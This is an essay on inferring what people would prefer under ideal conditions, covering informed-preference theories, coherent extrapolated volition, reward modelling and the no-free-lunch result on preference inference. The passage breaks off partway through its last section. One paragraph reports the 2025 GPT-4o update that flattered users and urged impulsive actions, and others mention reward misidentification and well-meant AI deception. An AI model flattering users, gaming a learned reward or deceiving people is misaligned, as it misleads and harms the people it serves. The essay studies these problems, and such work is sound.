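# Inferring what people would prefer under ideal conditions

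## What it means to infer a preference nobody has expressed

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer under stated better conditions, such as full information or longer reflection. Several fields try to estimate these preferences from choices people made and opinions they gave under other conditions. Economists do so when they ask whether a policy leaves people better off by their own standards, doctors when they decide for a patient who can no longer speak, and political scientists when they ask how voters would lean if they knew more about an issue. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, took up the problem in the 2000s.

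Suppose a customer opens an account online. Near the bottom of the page, a box that is already ticked allows the company to share her data with advertisers. She leaves it ticked and presses "continue". She may have read the terms and not minded, never noticed the box, or noticed it and thought that clearing it would cancel the account. The company's records are the same in each case, so they don't show what she would have chosen if she had understood the terms.

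The question is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened under conditions that did not hold. These ideal conditions are still vague, because "understood the terms" could mean that she read one clear paragraph or spent a year studying the advertising trade.

### Three gaps between the data and the target

The difficulty of the question depends a good deal on why the conditions did not hold. Sometimes somebody could have arranged them but did not. The company could have offered two empty boxes with a plain sentence beside each. It could still do that for the next thousand customers, and their choices would be decent evidence of what she would have chosen.

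Other conditions cannot be fully met. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defined a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. No customer will ever meet that standard. The company could give her an hour with a privacy lawyer, or a month to think, but even if her answers moved steadily in one direction, it would still have to extrapolate to what she would prefer if she knew everything relevant. Harsanyi accepted this and called informed preferences "theoretical constructs", unlike actual preferences, which he took to be observable. The philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, added that giving someone the knowledge and mental powers the ideal requires may change her psychology, and with it what one set out to measure. He did not think this a reason for scepticism,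 since ordinary surveys also disturb the preferences they record, but he thought it called for a theory of the disturbance.

The third possibility is that the situation is new. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistical prediction works where many people have faced similar choices, as when a streaming service guesses which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but it fails where there are no precedents. He proposes reasoning from values already known. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. The scorpion is an easy case for this method, since it matters almost entirely because of its effects on health,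 which everyone cares about. If an advertiser wanted the customer's records in order to build a talking copy of her, it would be much less obvious which of her known values this would affect, or how she would weigh them.

### The basic tools

A preference ranks options. The customer, for example, prefers keeping her data private to sharing it. A reward function gives each option a number for how much she wants it, say 2 for privacy, 1 for sharing with a few named partners and 0 for sharing with anyone who pays. Economists call much the same thing a utility function. Assigning these numbers requires that she can rank every pair of options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people always can, because some things they value may have no common scale.

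People also answer inconsistently, so the usual models predict probabilities of choice. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is the reward function and $\sigma$ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%. AI developers use this formula to fit reward models, which are trained models that predict which of two outputs people would prefer. They collect many pairs of chatbot answers with a record of which one a person chose, adjust the reward function until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted reward.

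The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a broader assumption that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the expected utility of the choice and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. She chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches perfect choice as $\beta$ grows. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this gives the logistic formula.

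Either way, the model treats every departure from the best option as random noise, which leads to the wrong conclusion about the customer. Suppose 95 of 100 similar customers leave the ticked box alone, and treat them as repeated draws from one chooser. The formula then gives a reward difference of ln(95/5), or about 2.9, in favour of sharing. If the box had started out empty and 95 of 100 had left it empty, the formula would have given 2.9 in favour of privacy. Inattention consistently favours the default, and a model that allows only for random noise counts that effect as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people's errors are systematic, so a model of noisy choice cannot recover what they want.

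Statisticians who study cause and effect describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each customer has one for every page she might have seen: the choice she would make with the ticked box, and the choice she would make with the clear text. She actually makes only one of these choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to chatbot training. For every prompt and every pair of possible answers, each rater has a choice she would make if she saw them, and the data contain only a tiny sample of those choices.

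Whether the sample can represent the rest depends on identification, which means that unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three assumptions that suffice to identify average choices.

- The recorded choice is the one the person would make when faced with exactly that pair.
- Nothing unobserved influences both what people see and how they judge it.
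- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition known as overlap.

If the company decides by coin toss who sees the clear page, a large enough trial shows what share of customers would agree to sharing after reading it, though not what this particular customer would have done. If the clear page appears only to people who click "learn more", even a large trial can't show this, because those who click are probably the worried ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same problem in chatbot data. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained without information about users' expertise will overestimate how much users in general like jargon.

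The three gaps can all be described as failures of overlap. The clear page cannot appear in the company's present records, but a trial would produce records that include it. The fully informed customer cannot appear in any records. The talking copy is missing because nobody has yet presented it to anyone.

Identification can also fail in part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that only differences in reward can be recovered from comparisons alone. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the difference is about 1.39, but rewards of 101.39 and 100 fit the data as well as rewards of 1.39 and 0. So the data show which answer people liked more, but not whether they thought either was good.

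In an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumed unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would include what our customer does after the ticked box, after the clear page and after ten years of reading. Christiano still considered the problem wide open, because predicting her behaviour more accurately does not separate the good part of her decisions from the mistakes. Separating them requires a normative assumption, meaning one about which behaviour counts as a mistake or which preference counts, and observation alone cannot supply it.

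Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. Suppose customers rate explanations of the data terms, and the clearer explanations also happen to be shorter. A reward model that has learned "shorter is better" will predict the ratings of other explanations from the same batch very well. But if the company then generates whatever text scores highest, it may get a notice two words long. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward passes its held-out test but produces poor behaviour once a system optimises for it. Optimising creates the shift because it produces cases unlike those in the sample.

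### Where the idea came from

The idea of informed preferences is older than the methods for inferring them. Harsanyi had argued since 1958 that a person's utility should be defined by their informed preferences, at least in ethics and welfare economics. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works best, when medicine A is the one that would help. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi saw no reason to satisfy a preference based on such a mistake.

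In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts without flattery, pressure or reward. Sennett objects in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that this test can count an alcoholic's craving as rational if he still wants to drink after losing his job and family and knowing perfectly well why. Brandt himself accepted that some desires learned early and firmly would pass. Harsanyi treats a similar case differently. If a drug addict concludes after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi counts that conclusion as his informed preference, even if he seldom has the willpower to act on it. The two accounts can therefore give different answers about what the same man prefers, even given the same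 facts, because Brandt's tests whether the craving survives and Harsanyi's relies on the man's own judgment of the craving.

Railton, who acknowledged a debt to Brandt, turned the ideal self into an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. If Lonnie-Plus were to find himself in Lonnie's place, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's test uses what the ideal self would advise, rather than what it wants for itself, and this matters because the ideal self has different needs. Someone who already knows everything has no wish to learn more, even though the real person may badly need to.

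Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea to alignment theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed having a powerful AI act on what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought faster. In his introductory example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's "volition" is for box B, even though his decision is for box A. He also graded such inferences by distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the inference once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, his present self would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that only short-distance inferences are safe between humans, because people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives.

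Ron, Lonnie and Fred are easy cases because each has a goal that nobody disputes and a false belief about how to reach it. Correcting the belief and keeping the goal shows what each would prefer. The addict is harder because his goals conflict. The customer may be harder still because she may have no settled view about privacy to apply the facts to. What she would conclude could then depend on how she came to think about it.

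In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to state such a target precisely enough for a machine to pursue. According to Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the approach defines the utility of a possible world as how good one would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This requires a description of the process instead of a list of human values. Christiano thought the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

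### Why alignment researchers want this target

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers whether an AI system should follow a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, or the preferences her behaviour reveals. Following instructions literally can produce results she did not want, and her intentions can rest on false information. Revealed preferences include choices made out of ignorance or addiction, and they provide little evidence of what people want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies, where a mistake may do great harm. These problems make it appealing to ask what she would want if she were informed and reasoned well.

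The matter is somewhat urgent because a system trained on immediate approval learns what pleases people at the moment of rating. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and said that its changes had weakened the main signal. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks, but it fits the diagnosis in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who clicked thumbs-up presumably liked the answers,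 but the clicks did not record what they would have thought of them a month later. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which moves the rating to a better moment, much as other developers might by asking for ratings in hindsight.

Gabriel notes that a system aimed at informed preferences has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes, so it no longer relies on observation alone. He adds that a well-informed person may still want to harm herself or others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an AI assistant should meet standards for good assistants that the people affected have agreed on. If people do construct their preferences this way, then for some questions there may be no fact about what a person would prefer until someone specifies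 how she is to think the question over.

That is why the work has to start with choosing the ideal conditions. The same customer may answer differently after reading one clear paragraph than after a year of study. Once the conditions are fixed, one can ask which data would settle the answer and what one must assume where they would not. The next step is to collect judgments from people in conditions as close to the chosen ones as money and patience allow. Most existing data come from worse conditions and need correction for how the page presented the choice and for what the chooser did not know. Careful judgments are expensive, so there will be few of them, and the next step is to predict them from quick answers or a handful of examples. The predictions must also cover uses of customer data that no customer has yet encountered. The final steps are to test the predictions against whatever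 careful judgments exist and to decide what to do with the box while doubt remains.

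## Choosing the ideal conditions

Writers on idealised preferences mostly choose from six conditions: more facts, more time, experience of the outcome, freedom from framing, coherence among the person's own judgments, and discussion with others. A method can combine several of these, but they require different data and can lead the same person to opposite preferences.

### Six candidate improvements

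The usual starting point is to give people the facts. The company could show a random half of its customers a page on who buys their records, what the buyers pay and how often the records leak. Such a trial covers only the facts that somebody chooses to put on the page. Asking people to imagine the facts takes less work. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider questions like "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" They think such questions improve on ordinary feedback, but only partly, because a person's existing beliefs can still distort her answer.

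The company could ask again after a week to learn how more time affects a customer's answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often plan to wait for a reward while it is far off, then prefer the immediate one when the moment arrives. A customer who accepts sharing at the checkout to get a discount might have refused a week earlier. Still, she may not use the extra time to look for facts she lacks, and may spend it rehearsing her first opinion.

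The experience condition requires people who have lived with both settings, say six months with sharing on and six with it off. The company should assign the order at random. Kanwal and Tran report that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The customer's initial preferences are probably like this, so if she picks the setting herself, her later approval is poor evidence that it suited her.

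A frame is a feature of how options are presented that changes what people choose without changing what they want. Comparing customers who saw a ticked box with customers who saw an empty one shows how much the tick affects their choices. But every question has some wording, so nobody can ask people what they want without using a frame. Some critics also doubt that people have rational preferences independent of any frame.

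Coherence needs no new information about the world, only many overlapping choices by the same person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different topping first, so consistency alone doesn't determine which preference to change. Arbital suggests offering all three toppings at once, finding out which the person would enjoy most, or explaining to her that her preferences are circular and asking what she wants done about it. If her answer varies wildly with the explanation, Arbital recommends using one of the simpler methods instead.

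Discussion can expose her to objections she would not have thought of. Deliberative polls survey people before and after a briefing and group discussion. The results show that people changed their minds, but it is harder to tell whether they were persuaded by an argument or wanted to get on with the group.

### One customer, two answers

Whether the customer would choose to share can depend on whether the ideal conditions give her more facts or more experience. Suppose that sharing earns her $40 a year in discounts, and that each year one sharer in 200 suffers a fraud costing $10,000. The expected loss is $50 a year, so if she knows these figures and cares only about the money, she should refuse. If she instead has a year's experience of sharing but doesn't know the figures, there is a 199 in 200 chance that she will have seen the discounts and no fraud, and she may well want to go on sharing.

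This conflict is fairly easy to resolve, because the experienced customer lacks a fact that matters by her own standards. Suppose instead that there is no fraud and she knows everything about the company's practices from the start. After a year with sharing on, she is used to adverts based on her purchases and thinks her old unease was silly. If sharing had been off that year, she would have grown to enjoy being left alone and would think the other version of her had gone numb. Neither version has a false belief about the company, so someone must decide whether the year of sharing taught her something or merely wore down her resistance. That decision is a normative assumption, and a no-free-lunch theorem shows that it can't be inferred from her behaviour alone.

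### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky tried to fit most of these improvements into the one sentence that defines coherent extrapolated volition, and he explained it clause by clause.

- "Knew more" deals with errors of fact, such as Fred's about the diamond.
- "Thought faster" deals with conclusions people have not yet reached. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find a simple way and prefer it. Yudkowsky stretched the phrase to include thinking smarter as well.
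- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person disowns. Fred decides to murder Steve, supposedly to protect others, but really because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together" brings in other people, since nobody normally forms her views alone in a padded cell. The procedure may still ignore some social influences, such as the pull of trash television.
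- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" restricts action to what is predictable. If humanity's later views depend on decisions it has not made yet, the AI should leave the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns disagreement. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%.
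- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude some of their own desires. The AI would find out whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky judged how far to trust an extrapolation by its distance from the person's present self, its spread, and its muddle. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Extrapolated wishes are "coherent" when many people's wishes strongly agree, those wishes have little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them.

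He also wanted a lower standard for stopping things than for making them happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. He thought this was probably a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but perhaps not a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. This part of the proposal seems to carry over most easily to ordinary cases. A shaky prediction that the customer would object to sharing is a decent reason to leave the box empty, but we shouldn't tick it for her on an equally shaky prediction that she would agree. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the young AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess.

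In the later, simpler version on Arbital, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of them would want the same thing. For example, it would protect people from being turned into paperclips but wouldn't choose their pizza toppings. According to Arbital, even this version is far too hard a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

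Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the answer might agree on the procedure, as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to run an experiment. This is easiest before anyone knows the result. The comparison is limited, though, because the designers of an extrapolation procedure have nothing like the electron to measure. If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything, Arbital concludes that the designers probably picked a silly way to extrapolate. They would then try another, so a bad result would count against their definition but hardly ever against the idea of extrapolation. Arbital itself warns that after a dozen attempts, the one that passes would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

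Combining people's wishes adds another danger. Suppose that people's representatives bargain over what the AI does, and that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create hell for everyone else. Count hell as −100, heaven as +1 and nothing at all as 0. For the other 99%, a breakdown in the talks is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

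which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over all the resources in return for a promise of no harm. Thomas Cederborg raised this problem, and in a note added to Arbital in 2023 Yudkowsky accepted it as more than sufficient reason not to bargain from that starting point. Perfect knowledge of what each person would want does not remove the problem, because the 1% really do want hell.

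### A long deliberation by one person

Christiano's 2012 version of indirect normativity starts from the judgment of one particular person, who has a computer to help her and a hypothetical period of deliberation far longer than any real life. At the end she produces a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI has to reason about how the deliberation would come out, much as a friend of the customer might guess what she would think after reading the terms. It does not have to run the deliberation itself.

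A later essay of his on Arbital moves the judgment from worlds to actions:

$$U'(a) = \text{how good I would judge action } a \text{ to be after idealised reflection}$$

The AI takes the action with the highest expected $U'$. Possible worlds are enormous, and a person might have to change a great deal before she could evaluate one, whereas actions are "close to home". Judging an action still requires understanding its consequences, but Christiano argues that the reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI cannot anticipate could not guide its choice. While the AI is unsure what the person would conclude, it can take that uncertainty into account when it acts.

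Someone who deliberates for centuries in a strange environment may go wrong in ways that nobody outside notices. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) replaces the single long deliberation with many short steps. At each step, a person chooses whom to trust with the next one, perhaps herself after a safe and ordinary day. Small errors can build up over these steps, but the paper accepts this risk because it also exists in ordinary life, where what people do today affects who will make their decisions tomorrow.

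The AI also doesn't have to know where the chain ends. It can keep people safe, gather resources they could use in many ways, and wait until they have worked out what they want. In the customer's case, that would mean not selling her records yet, because she can agree to a sale later but nobody can reliably get the records back once they are sold.

### One-step hypotheticals

A much more cautious proposal replaces long reflection with one-step hypotheticals. A one-step hypothetical is a short event, such as a friend's question, an email or an item on television, that makes a person consider something she was not thinking about. She need not answer aloud, but only picture the situation and judge one version of it better than another. Each such event $h$ that could happen to her within, say, a week would lead her to form a judgment $J_h$. The target is the set of all these judgments.

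Each event is short and has to be the first of its kind in the period, so that the AI has little opportunity to change her values while learning what they are. A long series of questions from a clever system could lead her to almost any view, whereas a single question about whether an advertiser may build a talking copy of her from her records would mostly bring out reactions she already has, even though the case is new to her.

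Nobody can ask her all these questions, so the AI must estimate her judgments from the few it can observe. Her judgments will also contradict one another, since her answer may change with the wording or the day. The proposal treats the pattern of contradictions as information about her, but it still needs a rule for resolving them.

One might object that the question creates the preference, because she could answer at random and then defend her answer to stay consistent. Kanwal and Tran lend this some support, concluding from work on framing and question order that asking people for a preference influences how it forms. Keeping the events hypothetical partly helps, because she cannot rationalise an answer she never gave, but the answer she would have given might still have been arbitrary.

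Of the three proposals, one-step hypotheticals probably protect best against manipulation but do the least to correct for ignorance. If someone has never heard of data brokers, her first reaction to a question about them is weak evidence of what she would prefer after learning how they work.

### Whether one mind could compare the options

Full-information accounts assume that a single person could know what every relevant life is like and rank them. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued against this assumption in the 1990s. Some experiences are possible only for someone who hasn't had certain others. For example, while the customer remembers reading a report that she was being tracked, she cannot find out what it is like never to have suspected it.

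She might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have the information, but her comparison could still depend on her temperament. If she is anxious, remembering the unsuspecting life may alarm her even though the life itself was pleasant, whereas the same memories may lead her to favour sharing if she is placid. The facts do not determine which temperament she should have when she compares the lives.

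This objection is serious for anyone who wants a complete ranking of possible lives, or for a customer deciding whether to join a monastery. It is much less serious for the data box. A person can remember a month of tailored adverts and a month without them reasonably well, and any distortion in the comparison is probably small compared with the effect of the ticked box. The objection is therefore strongest against the distant extrapolations that Yudkowsky already distrusted.

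### The order of the arguments

Even with the same facts and time, she might reach different conclusions depending on which argument she reads first, because an early argument can shape how she reads the later ones. Four arguments have 24 possible orders, and the condition "after considering all the arguments" doesn't specify which one to use.

A company can measure part of this effect. Suppose a random half of its customers read the case for privacy first, and 70% of them then refuse sharing. The other half read the case for sharing first, and 40% refuse. Then the answers of at least 30% of customers depend on the order. Equal refusal rates would not prove that order has no effect. If 50% refused in each group, the order might have affected nobody, or it might have affected everybody in ways that cancelled out. The company cannot tell which from this trial, because each customer can read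 the arguments for the first time only once.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a sharper example. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advert for someone to watch. Five years later the viewer thinks paperclips are wonderful, and he can find nothing wrong with how he reached this view. If asked what he thinks on reflection, he would repeat the view he was manipulated into. The paper proposes looking instead at all the adverts he might have seen. He had no strong preference among them beforehand, and after almost any of the others he would have thought the paperclips a bad outcome. The AI can therefore discount the opinion he formed after the marketer's advert without understanding how the advert worked.

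This also gives a rule for the 24 orders. If the customer refuses under 23 of them and accepts under one, there is reason to doubt the one exception. If the orders split evenly, averaging them favors neither choice, and these conditions do not settle her preference.

Averaging over conditions can also go wrong. The same authors imagine that most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and that only the normal atmosphere keeps them sane. An average over many atmospheres would then favour the conclusions people reach when mad. The authors suggest giving more weight to conditions like those to which people are adapted. That seems sensible for air, but it is harder to apply to arguments, because a good education is also an unusual condition.

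### Who chooses the conditions

If what is good for a person simply is whatever she would want under ideal conditions, nobody can call the conditions ideal because they lead to the right answer. There is no independent check, like the clock people can use to settle who is best at telling the time. If she had a fixed goal, like a line in a computer program, one could give her more knowledge and make sure that the goal stayed the same. But then one could read off the goal directly and would hardly need the idealisation.

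If the conditions must be justified without appealing to her views, full information looks like the best candidate, since it would at least remove her mistakes about how to get what she wants. It has two problems, however. A being that knew everything relevant would need a memory and a range of concepts far beyond any human's, and it might recommend something she could not understand even in outline. Full information also doesn't separate insight from manipulation. Suppose a film with nothing false in it leaves every viewer indifferent to privacy. Its viewers say that it opened their eyes, while everyone else says that it numbs people. The film's accuracy alone can't settle whether her ideal conditions include watching it.

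The alternative is to use her own views about how her preferences should form. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that everyone who idealises already does this. People may or may not endorse requirements such as rational reflection, full information and freedom from pressure, so choosing them expresses preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in a situation, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. For someone like this, a quiet month with a privacy lawyer might be the wrong way to find out what they prefer.

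They add that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The customer may mildly wish she were someone who guards her privacy and still greatly enjoy the tailored offers. They also distinguish what she wants to prefer from how she wants to come to prefer it. She might be happy to lose her interest in privacy by learning more but object to losing it through subliminal advertising, even if she ended up with the same opinion either way. This gives her some grounds for excluding the film, at least if she knows in advance how it works on people.

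Choosing the ideal conditions is circular. A person's present views about how to reflect well may be ignorant, and her idealised views would be better informed, but finding them already requires a choice of conditions. Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" doesn't avoid this problem. The most workable response seems to be to take short steps, starting with conditions she accepts now, letting her revise them after learning a little, and stopping when she no longer recognises the revisions as improvements. The starting point is partly arbitrary, but she can at least see it and object to it.

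So when idealising a person's preferences requires choosing among her goals, which it didn't in the case of Ron's medicine, the result depends partly on the conditions assumed. Anyone estimating what she would prefer should state those conditions, and should also report if the estimate changes under other conditions that she would find equally reasonable.

### Other targets for AI

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should do what is appropriate in its setting, which differs between a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative. They take this view because they think societies hold together through ways of handling conflict, despite disagreements that no amount of argument will remove. They reject the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's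 better self would endorse, and they suspect that aiming at alignment may end with one group imposing its values on others.

This is a good objection to expecting much agreement from extrapolation. The coherence requirement limits the danger because the AI is supposed to act only where people would agree. But if Leibo and colleagues are right, there may be few such cases. The objection is weaker against asking what one customer would prefer for herself. Leibo and colleagues also grant that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour. If ticked boxes are normal in her industry, calling them appropriate does not show that customers who understood them would accept them.

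Kazeev and Phan want to replace aggregated preferences with a fixed minimum standard. An AI should be competent at solving the user's problem while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Different values may guide it only once it meets that standard. They object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", so the AI would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. Their proposal would rule out such deception regardless of what anyone wanted.

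Kazeev and Phan draw part of their evidence from surveys in the Middle East. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable. The figure on connections measures what people believe happens, not what they want. Kazeev and Phan themselves call such attitudes rational adaptations to bad institutions. If so, the same people might prefer something quite different under fair institutions, and the data are a stronger argument against copying people's present preferences than against inferring what they would prefer under ideal conditions.

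The floor also depends on idealisation more than its name suggests. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, and they recommend research on what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences. They would judge competence by outcomes, with the user's goal determining which outcome counts. If that goal is unclear, an honest and competent assistant still has to work out what the user would want. The honesty constraint is still valuable because it stops the assistant from misleading her even when it predicts that she would approve later.

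Kanwal and Tran would focus on governing how AI systems change people's preferences rather than on satisfying those preferences. They want the changes to be free of manipulation and endorsed by people on reflection. This directly addresses the case of the two versions of the customer who each spent a year with a different setting, because it treats the company's influence on her as something to control. But Kanwal and Tran don't specify which version's endorsement counts, so someone still has to choose the conditions under which she reflects.

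Kazeev and Phan object to the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, because parties with bad values may agree on standards that reflect those values. One could require the parties to be informed and free from pressure, but that idealises the negotiation instead of the person. A negotiated standard still has an advantage in the case of the ticked box. If customers and companies agree that a form must present two empty boxes and a plain explanation, the customer can choose for herself, and nobody has to estimate what she would have preferred. A patient who can no longer speak cannot choose, so a rule telling the doctor to follow the patient's wishes still leaves the doctor to work out what those wishes would have been.

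## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

Ruth resolves at noon to skip dessert, and that night she eats it. A friend who wants to help her has to decide whether the resolution or the eating was the mistake. Even if the friend agrees that the answer should be what Ruth would prefer if she were informed and clear-headed, the friend has seen only what she did on an ordinary day, which doesn't show what that preference would be.

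Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ contains what she wants. The planner $p$ turns that reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and errors. Her policy $\pi$ is the complete list of what she does in every situation, so

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

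An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer $R$ from it. At least four pairs produce Ruth's behaviour, and each calls for different help.

| Reading | What Ruth wants ($R$) | How she gets from there to her behaviour ($p$) | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | To skip dessert | She plans well at noon, but near the food she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Keep dessert out of the house |
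| Enjoyment | To eat dessert | She chooses well at night, but at noon, full from lunch, she underrates how much she will enjoy it | Talk her out of the resolution |
| Ritual | To make the resolution and also to eat dessert | She makes no mistakes | Leave her alone |
| False label | To avoid sugar | She reasons well, but at night she trusts a carton that wrongly says "low sugar" | Show her the real sugar content |

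A friend who hides the dessert helps Ruth if temptation explains her behaviour, but only spoils her evening if she enjoys the ritual.

### Any reward fits some planner

Many readings besides these four also fit Ruth's behaviour. Suppose Ruth hates dessert more than anything else, but her planner outputs "resolve at noon, eat at night" for every reward function it receives. She would then do exactly what she did. The same construction works for any reward function and any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after the machine learning theorems showing that no method can do well on every problem without assumptions. They also see it as a case of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

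The proof shows only that at least one planner fits each reward function. In a small version of the problem, every reward function fits the same number of planners. Suppose Ruth either resolves or doesn't at noon, and either eats or skips dessert at night, and each of these four acts has a reward of 1 or −1. That makes 16 reward functions and four policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are $4^{16}$ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners turn it into what Ruth did. If the observer starts out thinking that all planners are equally likely, Ruth's behaviour doesn't change the odds that she loves dessert rather than hates it.

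Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy, much like the complete table that Christiano imagined. Suppose the friend shows Ruth the real sugar content and she eats the dessert anyway. This refutes the false-label reading as it stands, but she may still want to avoid sugar and have a planner that ignores nutritional figures after dark. New observations rule out some planners, but for every reward function, at least one planner still fits her behaviour. This problem is worse than the older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, because watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments would resolve the older ones that matter.

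Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can guarantee when a helper can't identify the person's reward function. Regret is the gap between what the person gets and the best she could have got, measured by her true reward function. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the helper does, her regret under at least one of them will be at least half the largest possible. Suppose the friend decides whether Ruth gets dessert, and her rewards for eating and for skipping can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Her regret can then be as high as 2. If the friend tosses a coin, her expected regret is never more than 1, and no other policy has a better guarantee. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so we can't use it to predict how badly a friend who makes sensible assumptions would do.

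### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest pairs are useless. They give three examples of such pairs.

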